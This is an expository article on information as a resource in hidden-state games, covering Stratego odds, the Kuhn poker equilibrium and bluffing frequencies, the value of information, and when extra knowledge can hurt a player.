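# Information as a resource in games with hidden state: poker, Hanabi, Stratego and StarCraft

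## How games hide their state

In an imperfect-information game, some player must act without knowing the full state of play. Poker is a familiar example because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Hanabi (a cooperative card game), Stratego (a board wargame), fog-of-war chess and the video game StarCraft are also imperfect-information games. Ordinary chess and Go are not, because both players see the whole board. Game theorists have studied imperfect-information games since the 1940s, and computer scientists use them to test programs that must act on guesses about what they cannot see. Information is a resource in all these games. Players give up moves, chips or pieces to get it, and they pass up gains to keep it from others. Murphy (2026), in *InfoChess*, calls it a central resource of such games but notes that it usually serves some other goal, such as winning material.

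### A decision in Stratego

Stratego gives each of two players 40 pieces, most of them soldiers with a rank from 1 to 10. A player sees where the enemy's pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn both ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. If Red has an 8, a strong piece, next to an unknown blue piece, Red must decide whether to attack without knowing which piece would win.

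In Stratego, if Red attacks with an 8 before any blue piece has revealed its rank, and every arrangement of Blue's pieces is equally likely, Red has a 75 percent chance of winning the battle. The 8 beats 30 of Blue's 40 pieces, ties with the two 8s, which removes both pieces, and loses to the six Bombs, the 9 and the 10. If Red remembers seeing the target move, it can't be a Bomb or the Flag. The 8 beats 29 of the 33 remaining candidates, so Red's chance of winning rises to 88 percent.

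Red must also consider what Blue knows. Suppose Red's 8 won an earlier battle, so Blue knows its rank, and the unknown piece has just moved next to it. If Blue never bluffs, the piece must be the 9 or the 10, and Red would lose the 8 by attacking. But Blue also has eight weak Scouts and might advance one in the hope that Red retreats. If Blue is as likely to advance any given Scout as the 9 or the 10, eight in ten approaching pieces are Scouts, and Red should attack. If Blue advances any given Scout only one-eighth as often, the odds are two to one that the piece is the 9 or the 10. The board looks the same in both cases, so Red has to judge how Blue plays, which in turn depends on what Blue expects Red to do.

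Attacking can be a mistake in Stratego even when the win is certain, because the battle shows the opponent which piece attacked. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which their program DeepNash could have taken an enemy 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability. They suggest that keeping the 9 hidden was probably worth more than capturing the 6. This is a natural guess, but the program's output can't confirm it, because it consists only of move probabilities.

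### The basic terms

The *hidden state* is the part of a game's true situation that at least one player cannot see. In Stratego, Red cannot see the ranks of the blue pieces. A *history* is the complete record of a game so far, including secret choices. An *information set* contains all the histories that a player cannot tell apart. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) puts two histories in the same set if the player has made the same observations and taken the same actions in both. In poker, according to *Abstraction Agent* (2026), the player's own cards and the public history identify the information set. A player who holds two aces and faces a raise is in the same information set whichever of the 1,225 possible hands the opponent has.

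A *belief* is a probability distribution over the hidden state, held by one player. Red's 88 percent came out of one. A *strategy*, which the computing literature calls a policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each information set. The rule cannot treat two histories in the same set differently, because the player has no way of knowing which one is real. "Play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each" is a complete strategy for that game. (Rock-paper-scissors counts as an imperfect-information game because the players move at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice.)

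A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, two players are in equilibrium when each picks among the three moves at random with equal probability. Equilibria of games with hidden state usually need this sort of randomness. Zhang and Sandholm point out that in fog-of-war chess, if a player follows a fixed plan that the opponent knows, the opponent is in effect playing ordinary chess with a full view of the board, while the player still sees only part of it.

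*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short. It is the amount a best-responding opponent could win against the strategy, beyond the game's equilibrium value; *StratFormer* (2026) defines it this way. The subtraction matters because some games favour one seat even when both sides play perfectly. For a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ in a two-player game, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, average over the two seats:

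expl(π) = [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

Here J is player 1's expected winnings, the maximum is over every strategy π₁′ player 1 could switch to, and the minimum is over every strategy π₂′ player 2 could switch to. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. That profit of 0.25 per game is the strategy's exploitability. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, and a pair of strategies with exploitability 0 is a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability doesn't measure how much a strategy would win from a weak opponent. Always playing paper is the best reply to someone who always plays rock, but its exploitability is also 1.

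All of this assumes a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as in two-player poker without a fee to the house. An equilibrium guarantees much less in a *cooperative* game such as Hanabi, in which all players share one score. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can adopt their strategy from any equilibrium and keep its guarantee against every opponent. In Hanabi, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), a strategy is only as good as its fit with the teammates' strategies, and some equilibria are plainly bad. For example, if no player uses hints to convey information and everyone ignores hints, no player gains by being the only one to change.

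*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a puzzle in which teammates sometimes do best by ignoring their private information. A victim is behind one of two doors. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and each must pick a door without talking. The team scores 10 if both choose correctly and −10 if both choose wrongly. If splitting up loses the team 2 points, both should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best plan is for both to enter a door fixed in advance, which averages 0. A rescuer who could see both signals and direct both people would average 6 in either version.

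### Why a game differs from a one-player problem

A lone decision-maker can face hidden state too. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or *POMDP*, in which the state changes according to fixed probabilities and an agent receives rewards but sees only partial signals of the state. Minesweeper is close to a pure case. The computer places mines at random, and each click gives the player evidence about where they are. POMDPs are hard to solve, but all the evidence about the hidden state is in the agent's own history, so the agent can summarize that history as a belief and forget the rest without losing anything.

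With a second player, a belief about the cards or pieces alone is no longer enough. To predict what happens next, a player must predict the opponent's actions, which depend on a history the player has never seen. The player therefore also needs beliefs about what the opponent has seen. The opponent has the same problem, which leads to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary is enough. The example above was a mild case, since the right belief for Red to hold about the blue piece depended on whether Blue knew about the 8. Poker programs avoid part of this regress by starting from *common knowledge*, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. They use the cards on the table, the bets so far and the players' strategies to compute a "public belief state", which a later section covers.

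The other difference is where the hidden state comes from. Minesweeper places its mines at random, but in Stratego an opponent chooses where to put the Bombs, thinking about where an attacker would expect them. A clever opponent can therefore anticipate a player's reasoning about typical Bomb positions and put the Bombs elsewhere.

Hidden state changes what a move is worth. In chess or Go, a player can look for the move that leads to the best position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues observe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that under hidden state, the value of a decision also depends on the strategies the players followed earlier and on what they would have done in situations that never came up, because these shape what each side should now believe. In poker, a large bet with a strong hand earns more if the same player would sometimes have made it with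 a weak one. The next section shows this in Kuhn poker, a three-card game.

A game does reduce to a one-player problem if the opponents' strategies never change, because a player can then treat them as part of the world. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this holds only for fixed opponents. It fails during *self-play*, in which a program trains by playing against itself or its earlier versions, because every opponent is changing too.

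### What each game hides

In **Texas hold'em**, each player gets two private cards, the hole cards. Five shared cards then come face up in three stages: three cards (the flop), one (the turn) and one more (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage, and each may fold, match the current bet or raise it. In the no-limit form, a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack. Chance creates the hidden state, since the cards are dealt at random. If two or more players remain after the last round of betting, they reveal their hole cards at the showdown, and the best five-card hand wins the pot. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without having to show any cards, so the other players may never find out whether the bet was a bluff.

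**Hanabi** turns this around. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Hands have five cards with two or three players, and four cards with more. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

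- give a hint, which spends one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand;
- discard a card, which wins back a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not come next in its stack.

In Hanabi, the score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, and a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Hints are the only legal way to tell a teammate about a card, but players see every action and can also draw inferences from plays and discards.

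In **Stratego**, the players choose the hidden state themselves. Before the first move, each arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, with the ranks turned away from the opponent. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the enemy with no legal move. Higher rank beats lower, with a few exceptions. The Spy, the weakest piece, captures the 10 if the Spy attacks first, and only Miners can remove Bombs. Battles reveal the ranks of the pieces involved. Players can also learn something from movement, since a piece that moves can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and a piece that crosses several squares in one move must be a Scout.

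**Fog-of-war chess** starts from the normal position, so both players know where every piece is at first. After every move, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could legally move to. If a pawn is blocked, its owner knows that something is in front of it but not what. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the king, which may well move into an attack its owner could not see. Players gain information mainly by moving pieces to where they command more squares. A capture also reveals the capturing piece's new position to the opponent.

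**StarCraft** is a real-time war game in which both players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies simultaneously. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they do not know what the opponent is building or where the enemy army has gone. A player can find out by sending a unit to scout, which takes that unit away from other work and may get it killed. Some units can also cloak or burrow, and then even nearby enemies cannot see them without a detector.

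### How much is hidden

Researchers usually measure hidden state by counting possibilities, but they count different things. Hold'em has 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 two-card hands. Sokota and colleagues count more than 5×10²⁷ deals in five-player Hanabi, but any one player faces far fewer possibilities, because they see all the other hands and are unsure of only their own four cards. With 25 kinds of card, that leaves fewer than 25⁴ = 390,625 possible hands.

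Each Stratego army has one Flag, six Bombs, one Spy, eight Scouts, five Miners, four each of the 4s, 5s and 6s, three 7s, two 8s, one 9 and one 10. Swapping two identical pieces changes nothing, so the number of set-ups is 40! / (6! × 8! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!), or about 1.4×10³³. Each player knows their own set-up and has to guess the other's. Squaring the number gives about 2×10⁶⁶ for both armies. Perolat and colleagues give 10⁶⁶ as the number of deployments "for each player", but that is the figure for the pair.

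Zhang and Sandholm construct a fog-of-war chess position in which all the pawns are locked together, the other pieces move around behind them, and one player's information set holds about 2×10⁹ positions. Information sets in real games are far smaller because both players try to see more of the board. The average was 17,264 positions when Zhang and Sandholm's program played.

| Game | What the number counts | Size |
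|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em | Two-card hands a player can hold | 1,326 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Positions in one information set | Up to about 2×10⁹ in a constructed case |
| Hanabi, five players | Deals | More than 5×10²⁷, by the count of Sokota and colleagues |
| Stratego | Set-ups for one player | About 1.4×10³³ |
| Stratego | Set-ups for both players together | About 2×10⁶⁶ |

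## Why a player with secrets must bluff

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve with pencil and paper, and the solution includes bluffs. Kuhn created it in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) by simplifying poker until he could compute every optimal strategy. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Alice and Bob each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and draw a card, and neither sees the other's card or the third. Alice acts first and may bet one chip or check, which means declining to bet. If she bets, Bob either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. If she checks, Bob may check or bet, and if he bets, Alice calls or folds. Nobody may raise. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips from the loser if a bet was called, and one otherwise.

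Several decisions are easy. A player who faces a bet should always call with the King and fold the Jack. Bob should always bet the King after a check, since he can't lose. Betting the Queen is pointless, because a Jack will fold and only a King will call. The remaining questions are how often Alice should bet the Jack and the King on her first action, how often Bob should bet the Jack after a check, and how often each player should call a bet with the Queen.

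### Betting only with the King

Suppose Bob bets after a check only when he has the King. Once Alice notices, she folds her Queen to every bet. Bob's King then wins one chip, the same as if he had checked. The option to bet after a check therefore gains him nothing, and without that option the game is worth 1/18 of a chip per hand to Alice. If Bob bluffs at the correct rate, the game is worth 1/18 of a chip per hand to him.

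Alice has the same problem. If she always bets her King and never her Jack, Bob folds his Queen when she bets, and her King never wins an extra chip. Her checks also reveal that she doesn't have the King, so if Bob holds the Jack, he knows she has the Queen and can try to bluff her into folding. Her best option then is to call two-thirds of his bets with the Queen, but she still loses 1/9 of a chip per hand against good play, twice what she would lose with optimal play.

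### The equilibrium

A player who sometimes calls and sometimes folds with the same card must expect the same result from both, or they would always pick the better one. One can therefore find an equilibrium by choosing each player's frequencies so that the opponent does equally well with either option. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* calls this the indifference principle. Kuhn poker has four such indifference conditions.

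- Bob has the Queen and Alice bets. Let α be the probability that Alice bets a Jack and β the probability that she bets a King. Folding costs Bob 1. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King. The two are equal when 2α − 2β = −(α + β), so β = 3α. Since β can't exceed 1, α lies between 0 and 1/3.
- Alice has the Jack. If she checks, she loses 1. If she bets, she loses 2 to the King. Against the Queen she wins 1 if Bob folds and loses 2 if he calls. If c is the probability that he calls, the bet averages ½(−2) + ½(1 − 3c), which equals −1 when c = 1/3.
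- Alice has the Queen, checks, and Bob bets. Folding costs 1. Bob always bets the King, and he bets the Jack with some probability b. Calling costs the same as folding when 2b − 2 = −(1 + b), so b = 1/3.
- Bob has the Jack and Alice checks. If he checks too, he loses 1. If he bets, he wins 1 when Alice folds a Queen and loses 2 when she calls. Alice checks every Queen but only a fraction 1 − 3α of her Kings. If q is the probability that her Queen calls, Bob is indifferent when (1 − 3q) − 2(1 − 3α) = −(2 − 3α), so q = α + 1/3.

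The full solution is:

| Card | Alice's first action | Alice facing a bet after checking | Bob after a check | Bob facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 | Folds |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability α + 1/3 | Checks | Calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bets with probability 3α | Calls | Bets | Calls |

Bob has only one equilibrium strategy, and it requires him to bluff. Alice can choose any α from 0 to 1/3. If she picks 0, she never bluffs, but she also never bets first with the King.

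Alice loses 1 chip on average with the Jack. With the Queen, she wins 1 when Bob has the Jack and checks, which happens a third of the time, and loses 1 on average otherwise, so her overall average is −1/3. With the King, she always wins at least 1 chip. She wins a second chip one time in six, because half the time Bob has a card he might put in another chip with, and he does so a third of the time. Her average with the King is therefore 7/6. Averaged over the three cards, she loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed Alice's disadvantage to having to act first.

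With a Jack, Alice loses one chip on average whether she bets or checks. She still profits from bluffing because Bob must then call some bets with his Queen, and she makes some of those bets with a King.

### Any bet into any pot

The same reasoning covers other bet sizes. Suppose Alice bets B into a pot of P on the last round, and Bob's hand beats her bluffs but loses to her value bets (bets with a strong hand, made in the hope of a call). By calling, Bob risks B to win P + B. He breaks even when

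bluffs / value bets = B / (P + B)

If Alice bluffs by betting B into a pot of P, she breaks even on average when Bob calls with a fraction P / (P + B) of the hands that beat a bluff.

In Kuhn poker the pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so there should be one bluff for every three value bets, and the defender should call with two-thirds of the hands that beat a bluff. Alice bets the Jack with probability α and the King with probability 3α, and Bob bets the Jack a third as often as the King. When Alice bluffs with the Jack, Bob holds a Queen or a King. He calls with every King and a third of his Queens, which is two-thirds of the total. The same rule explains why Alice calls more often with the Queen as α rises. The more Kings she bets at the start, the fewer she has left to call with after a check, so she must call with more of her Queens.

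Larger bets allow more bluffs. With a bet the size of the pot, the bettor can bluff once for every two value bets, and the defender calls half the time. With a bet of twice the pot, the bettor can bluff twice for every three value bets, and the defender calls a third of the time.

Ferguson and Ferguson analyze a situation they call Basic Endgame. Alice draws a card that is either a certain winner or a certain loser, and Bob knows only the odds. Suppose each player has put in one chip, Alice may bet two more, and she draws a winner one time in four. In 24 average hands, she has 6 winners and 18 losers. If she never bluffs, Bob folds to every bet and she loses half a chip per hand on average. If she bluffs with 3 of the 18 losers, she loses only a quarter of a chip per hand, whatever Bob does. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) gives the same example and the same bluffing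 rate of one losing hand in six.

When more betting is to come, a player should start with more bluffs and abandon some of them later. By the formulas of Ferguson and Ferguson, a player who plans two pot-sized bets should make the first with five losing hands for every four winning ones. If the opponent calls, the player bluffs again with two of the five. The last bet then has one bluff for every two winning hands, the same ratio as for a single pot-sized bet.

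### Hiding a strong hand

Alice's King earns an average of 7/6 chips whether she bets it or checks it. Betting wins her an extra chip when Bob calls with the Queen, and checking wins her one when he bluffs with the Jack. Poker players call checking a strong hand slow-playing or trapping, and Kuhn called it "underbidding". If Bob never bluffed, a King that checked would win only the ante.

Betting and checking the King are exactly tied because the bet equals the ante. Kuhn solved the game for other sizes too. With an ante of a and a bet of b, Bob's Queen calls with probability (2a − b)/(2a + b), and his Jack bluffs with probability b/(2a + b). As the bet grows, Bob calls less and bluffs more. So if the bet is smaller than the ante, Alice should always bet her King and bluff with her Jack at the usual rate. If it is larger, she should always check the King and never bluff. Once the bet reaches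 twice the ante, Bob stops bluffing too and the game is worth exactly 0.

Slow-playing also protects Alice's other checks. If she always bets the King, Bob knows she doesn't have it when she checks, and she has to call with two-thirds of her Queens, compared with only a third if she always checks the King. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) describes equilibria of a three-player version, with an Ace added, in which players also sometimes check a King or an Ace to tempt a weaker hand into betting.

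### Why the choice must be random

The mathematics of bluffing is older than Kuhn poker. In 1938 the French mathematician Émile Borel analysed a game in which a player had to bet or fold. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern included a better model in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. In their game, each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. The first player may bet or check, and the second may only call or fold. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves this game again using the indifference principle. With a pot-sized bet, the first player should bet with every hand above 7/9, bluff with every hand below 1/9, and check the rest. The second player should call with hands above 5/9.

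These numbers fit the general rule. The bettor bluffs once for every two value bets, and the opponent calls with half the hands that beat a bluff. The bluffs come from the worst hands, which would lose anyway if both players showed their cards. A middling hand often wins when the cards are shown, so bluffing with it gives up some of its value.

Von Neumann's player follows a fixed rule with no randomness, and always bets with a hand of 0.05. The opponent still can't read the bet, because it could come from the top or the bottom of the range. A fixed rule therefore leaks information only when the opponent can work backwards from the action to the hand. Kuhn's deck has just one Jack. If Alice always bets it, along with the King, half her bets are bluffs and Bob gains by calling. If she never bets it, he gains by folding. She has to bet it at random, some of the time. Norman's *Bluffing as a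 mixed strategy* shows that von Neumann's solution also depends on allowing only one bet size. If the first player can choose among many sizes, that equilibrium disappears, and in the solution Norman proposes, the player bluffs at random with weak hands.

Bet sizes can leak information too, since a player who bets big with strong hands and small with bluffs reveals which is which. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler for the endgame in which a player holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. Whenever the player should bluff with only some of the losing hands, the player should bet the maximum with both kinds of hand. An opponent can profit from any smaller bet at no risk.

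A player can randomise by picking a complete plan at random before the game starts, or by making a separate random choice at each decision. In Kuhn's game, Alice has 27 complete plans and Bob has 64, and Kuhn found twelve basic optimal mixtures for Alice. When he rewrote them as probabilities at each decision, all twelve fell on the single line described by α. In 1953 he proved more generally that players lose nothing by randomising one decision at a time in any finite game where they remember everything they have seen and done. A strategy in such a game can therefore be written as a set of probabilities at each information set.

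### How much of bluffing is psychology

Kuhn's solution doesn't depend on Bob's face, his habits or what he thinks of Alice. This counters the common belief, which Kuhn cited at the start of his paper, that bluffing is psychological and so beyond mathematics. In the endgame above, Bob should call a pot-sized bet half the time as long as Alice's chance of having the winning card is below two-thirds, so he doesn't even need to know the exact chance.

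Players do give away information through nerves or hesitation, and poker players call these signals tells. Ferguson and Ferguson treat tells as information from outside the rules. A player can't adjust for a signal they don't know they are sending. But a player can win without reading the opponent. The Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues did not adapt to Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, yet it won 15 of their 20 games and lost one. Niemeijer could adapt to the program between games.

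Psychology matters more against weak players, because equilibrium play often fails to punish their mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) compares how much an equilibrium player wins from various flawed opponents in Kuhn poker with how much a perfect reply to each would win. The figures are in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

| Opponent | Equilibrium play wins | Best reply wins |
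|---|---|---|
| Folder: never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calling station: calls far too often, bets only the King | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Maniac: always bets the Jack and King, always calls with the Queen | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Nit: bets and calls only with the King | 0.000 | 0.250 |

(Murgoci and colleagues give α as 1/3, but their equilibrium figures match α = 0.1.)

The nit plays badly but loses nothing to an equilibrium player. Because the nit folds the Queen to every bet, Alice's Jack does better than usual when she bluffs, and her King does worse. She bets three Kings for every Jack, so the gain and the loss cancel exactly. An equilibrium player profits only when an opponent makes a play that is bad against everyone, such as folding a King or calling with a Jack. To beat the nit, a player has to leave equilibrium, bluff with every Jack and fold the Queen to every bet.

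That reply wins 1/6 of a chip per hand from the nit in the first seat, but it is easy to beat. If the opponent catches on and starts calling with the Queen and bluffing with the Jack, it loses half a chip per hand, nine times the equilibrium loss. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that balances exploiting an opponent against the risk of being exploited. It estimates the opponent's habits, then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows those habits with probability p and plays freely otherwise. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with two rounds of betting, setting p to one-half against one flawed opponent captured 46 percent of the best reply's gain with 6 percent of its exploitability. Before using a new strategy, the program computes the most that any opponent could win against it and rejects the strategy if that figure is over a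 fixed budget. A wrong guess about the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't make the program more exploitable than the budget allows.

A player must also learn the opponent's habits before exploiting them, and a short match leaves little time. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) tested this in Kuhn poker against opponents whose strategies never changed. The paper's better method needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum profit against one opponent, and several hundred against most others. That method could still beat the equilibrium result in a short match. Learning for about 50 hands and then exploiting worked well in matches of up to 400 hands.

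Murgoci and colleagues instead trained a neural network on many flawed opponents in advance and let it see the earlier hands of each match. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 chips per hand from the players it had trained against, where perfect replies would average 0.41. Without the earlier hands, it won only 0.09. Against unfamiliar opponents, it won only 0.10 out of a possible 0.20.

Every equilibrium strategy guarantees Alice the same average result, but her choice of α affects how much she learns about Bob. Hoehn and colleagues found that a player learned more about the opponent by using the equilibrium strategies that bet often, with the King bet more than 70 percent of the time. If Alice never bets, she can't find out how often Bob calls with the Queen.

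## What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is the change in a player's expected payoff from an extra observation. It is easiest to calculate when nobody else reacts to the observation.

Suppose Bob holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and Alice bets. Alice bluffs too rarely, so only one in five of her bets comes from a Jack. Calling would lose Bob 1.2 chips on average, so he folds and loses 1. Now suppose Alice's hand trembles, without her noticing, on 80 percent of her bluffs and 5 percent of her bets with the King. When Bob sees a tremble, the chance of a bluff is 80 percent, so he calls and wins 1.2 chips on average. Alice trembles on one bet in five, and Bob folds to the rest. His average result improves from −1 to −0.56, so the tell is worth 0.44 chips each time he faces this decision. Seeing Alice's card would be worth 0.6 chips.

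In general, for an observation y and a choice of action a with payoff u,

value of information = Σ p(y) · max E[u(a) | y] − max E[u(a)]

where each maximum is over the actions. The first term is the average payoff from choosing after seeing y, and the second is the payoff from choosing without it.

A free observation never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, because the player can ignore it. Bob could fold whether or not Alice's hand trembles, and he would lose 1 chip as before. David Blackwell proved a stronger result in 1953, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) restate in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. A signal is *garbled* if it has passed through extra noise, as when a friend watches Alice's hand for Bob and sometimes reports it wrongly. Blackwell showed that a garbled signal is never better than the original for any decision. He also showed that if one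 signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a garbled version of it. When neither signal is a garbled version of the other, each is better for some decision.

### Bits and decisions

Another way to measure information is by how much uncertainty it removes. The *entropy* of a belief that gives probability p to each possibility is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

measured in bits. It is 0 when the player is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Murphy, for example, tracks the entropy of each player's belief about where the enemy king is. The *expected information gain* of an observation is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the same quantity under its usual name in information theory, mutual information.

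An observation can remove a lot of entropy without being useful. In the Stratego decision from the first section, Red's 8 can attack an unknown piece that has moved. There are 33 equally likely candidates, and the 8 beats 29 of them. Learning whether the piece is a Scout would give Red an expected 0.80 bits of information. But the answer is worth nothing for this decision. Red should attack either way, since the 8 beats every Scout and 21 of the 25 other candidates.

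If Red asked instead whether the piece is the 9 or the 10, the expected gain would be only 0.33 bits, but a "yes" would save Red's 8. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and anything else as 0, knowing the answer raises Red's average from 27/33 to 29/33.

An observation can change a decision without reducing entropy. Before the tremble, Bob thinks the odds are four to one that Alice has the King. Afterwards, he thinks they are four to one that she has the Jack. The entropy is 0.72 bits both times, but Bob now calls instead of folding.

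The two measures agree when the expected information gain is zero, because the observation then never changes the player's belief and so can't improve a decision. Otherwise, more bits need not mean a higher payoff. Bertschinger and colleagues note that this is why the economists Radner and Stiglitz rejected any single number as a measure of information. If Red swapped the answer about the 9 and the 10 for the answer about Scouts, Red would have more than twice as many bits but a lower payoff.

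### The price of a peek

In a game, the opponent may react to what a player knows. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (Metzner and Zwillinger, 2020) analyzes a version of the game in which players can look at the undealt third card, which tells them the opponent's card. The table shows Alice's average result with each card when both players know who is peeking and play optimally.

| Who sees the other's card | Alice's Jack | Alice's Queen | Alice's King | Average per hand |
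|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1/3 | 7/6 | −1/18 |
| Only Bob | −1 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/9 |
| Only Alice | −1 | 0 | 4/3 | 1/9 |
| Both | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is the ordinary equilibrium from the previous section. The others follow from the same indifference principle.

**Only Bob peeks.** Alice can't bluff with the Jack because Bob will call, so she loses 1. Her King wins only 1 because Bob never puts a second chip in against it. With the Queen she checks. Bob then bets whenever he has the King, and he bluffs with a third of his Jacks so that Alice gains nothing by always calling or always folding. She calls two-thirds of his bets, so bluffing with the Jack does no better for him than checking. Her Queen wins 1 on average against the Jack and loses 5/3 against the King, which averages to −1/3. Her average over the three cards is (−1 − 1/3 + 1)/3 = −1/9.

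**Only Alice peeks.** Bob can't bluff with the Jack, because Alice will call with anything. With the Queen, she wins 1 against the Jack and loses 1 against the King, averaging 0. When Bob has the Queen, Alice bets every King and a third of her Jacks, and Bob calls two-thirds of the time. With the King, she wins 5/3 against the Queen and 1 against the Jack, averaging 4/3. With the Jack, she loses 1 on average, whether she bluffs or not. Her average across the three cards is (−1 + 0 + 4/3)/3 = 1/9.

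If both players peek, neither puts in a second chip with the lower card, so the player with the higher card wins 1 chip. Each player has the higher card half the time, so the game is worth 0 to both.

Alice's peek is worth 1/6 of a chip per hand, since it moves her from −1/18 to 1/9. Bob's is worth only 1/18, because he already earns 1/18 by acting second. A player who is the only one to peek wins 1/9 on average in either seat, because the other player wins 1 with the King, loses 1 with the Jack and loses 1/3 with the Queen.

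Looking at the cards one by one gives the same answer. Bob's peek only stops him from putting a second chip in against Alice's King, which he would otherwise do one time in six when she has it. Alice's peek protects her Queen from bluffs and makes Bob call more often when she has the King.

The value of a peek also depends on what the opponent can see. Bob's peek is worth 1/18 if Alice isn't peeking and 1/9 if she is. Alice's peek is worth 1/6 if Bob isn't peeking and 1/9 if he is. Metzner and Zwillinger also let the players peek only some of the time. When both peek in 90 percent of hands, the game is still worth 0, and a small change in either player's rate doesn't affect that value.

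A secret peek is worth more. If Alice doesn't know that Bob can see her card and keeps playing any of her equilibrium strategies, his peek is worth 1/6 per hand, three times its value when she knows. If Bob doesn't know that Alice is peeking, her peek is worth 7/18, more than twice its value when he knows. (Metzner and Zwillinger conclude that Bob gains more than Alice from a secret peek, but the total they give for his case doesn't match the entries in their own table.)

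### When knowing more hurts

Alice and Bob each gain from a peek even when the other knows about it. In some other games, a player is worse off when the other players know they have information. The standard example is the Cournot duopoly, a model in which two firms make the same product. Suppose neither firm has costs, and the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂ when they produce q₁ and q₂ units.

A firm that expects its rival to produce q units earns the most by producing (120 − q)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. If firm 2 instead sees firm 1's choice before making its own, and firm 1 knows this, firm 1 can work out that firm 2 will produce (120 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(60 − q₁/2), which is highest at q₁ = 60. Firm 2 produces 30, and the price is 30. Firm 1 earns 1,800 and firm 2 earns 900.

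The argument about ignoring an observation fails here because firm 2 can't credibly promise to ignore what it sees. If firm 1 believed that firm 2 would produce 40 regardless, its best reply would be 40 too. But once firm 1 has produced 60, firm 2 earns 800 by producing 40 and 900 by producing 30. Firm 2 loses because firm 1 knows about the observation. If firm 1 didn't know, it would produce 40, and firm 2 would see that, produce 40 and still earn 1,600. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* argues more generally that free information no longer has negative value once the assumption of common knowledge is relaxed.

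Information can also hurt every player. In an example by Bassan and others, retold by Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, two players guess the colour of a card in turn, and the second hears the first guess. If they guess the same colour, they get $2 each. Otherwise the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither knows the colour, the second player always picks the opposite of the first, and each earns $3 on average. If both know it, both name it and get $2 each.

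*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) shows that information can help everyone, only the player who receives it, only a player who doesn't, or nobody. This can happen even in coordination games, where one might expect public information to help. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* describes an experiment in which pairs of participants saw two possible games, and each chose whether to learn, for free, which one they were about to play. Each was also told what the other had chosen. Participants recognised that openly refusing the information could make their partner more cooperative.

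### Why zero-sum games are an exception

Bassan and colleagues found only one class of games in which information never hurts the player who gets it: zero-sum games in which the players start with the same beliefs. With two players, this is because an equilibrium strategy in such games guarantees a minimum expected payoff. If Alice gets an extra observation and Bob knows it, she can ignore it and play her old strategy, which still guarantees her the same minimum whatever Bob does. Firm 2's 1,600 was not guaranteed, because it depended on firm 1 choosing to produce 40.

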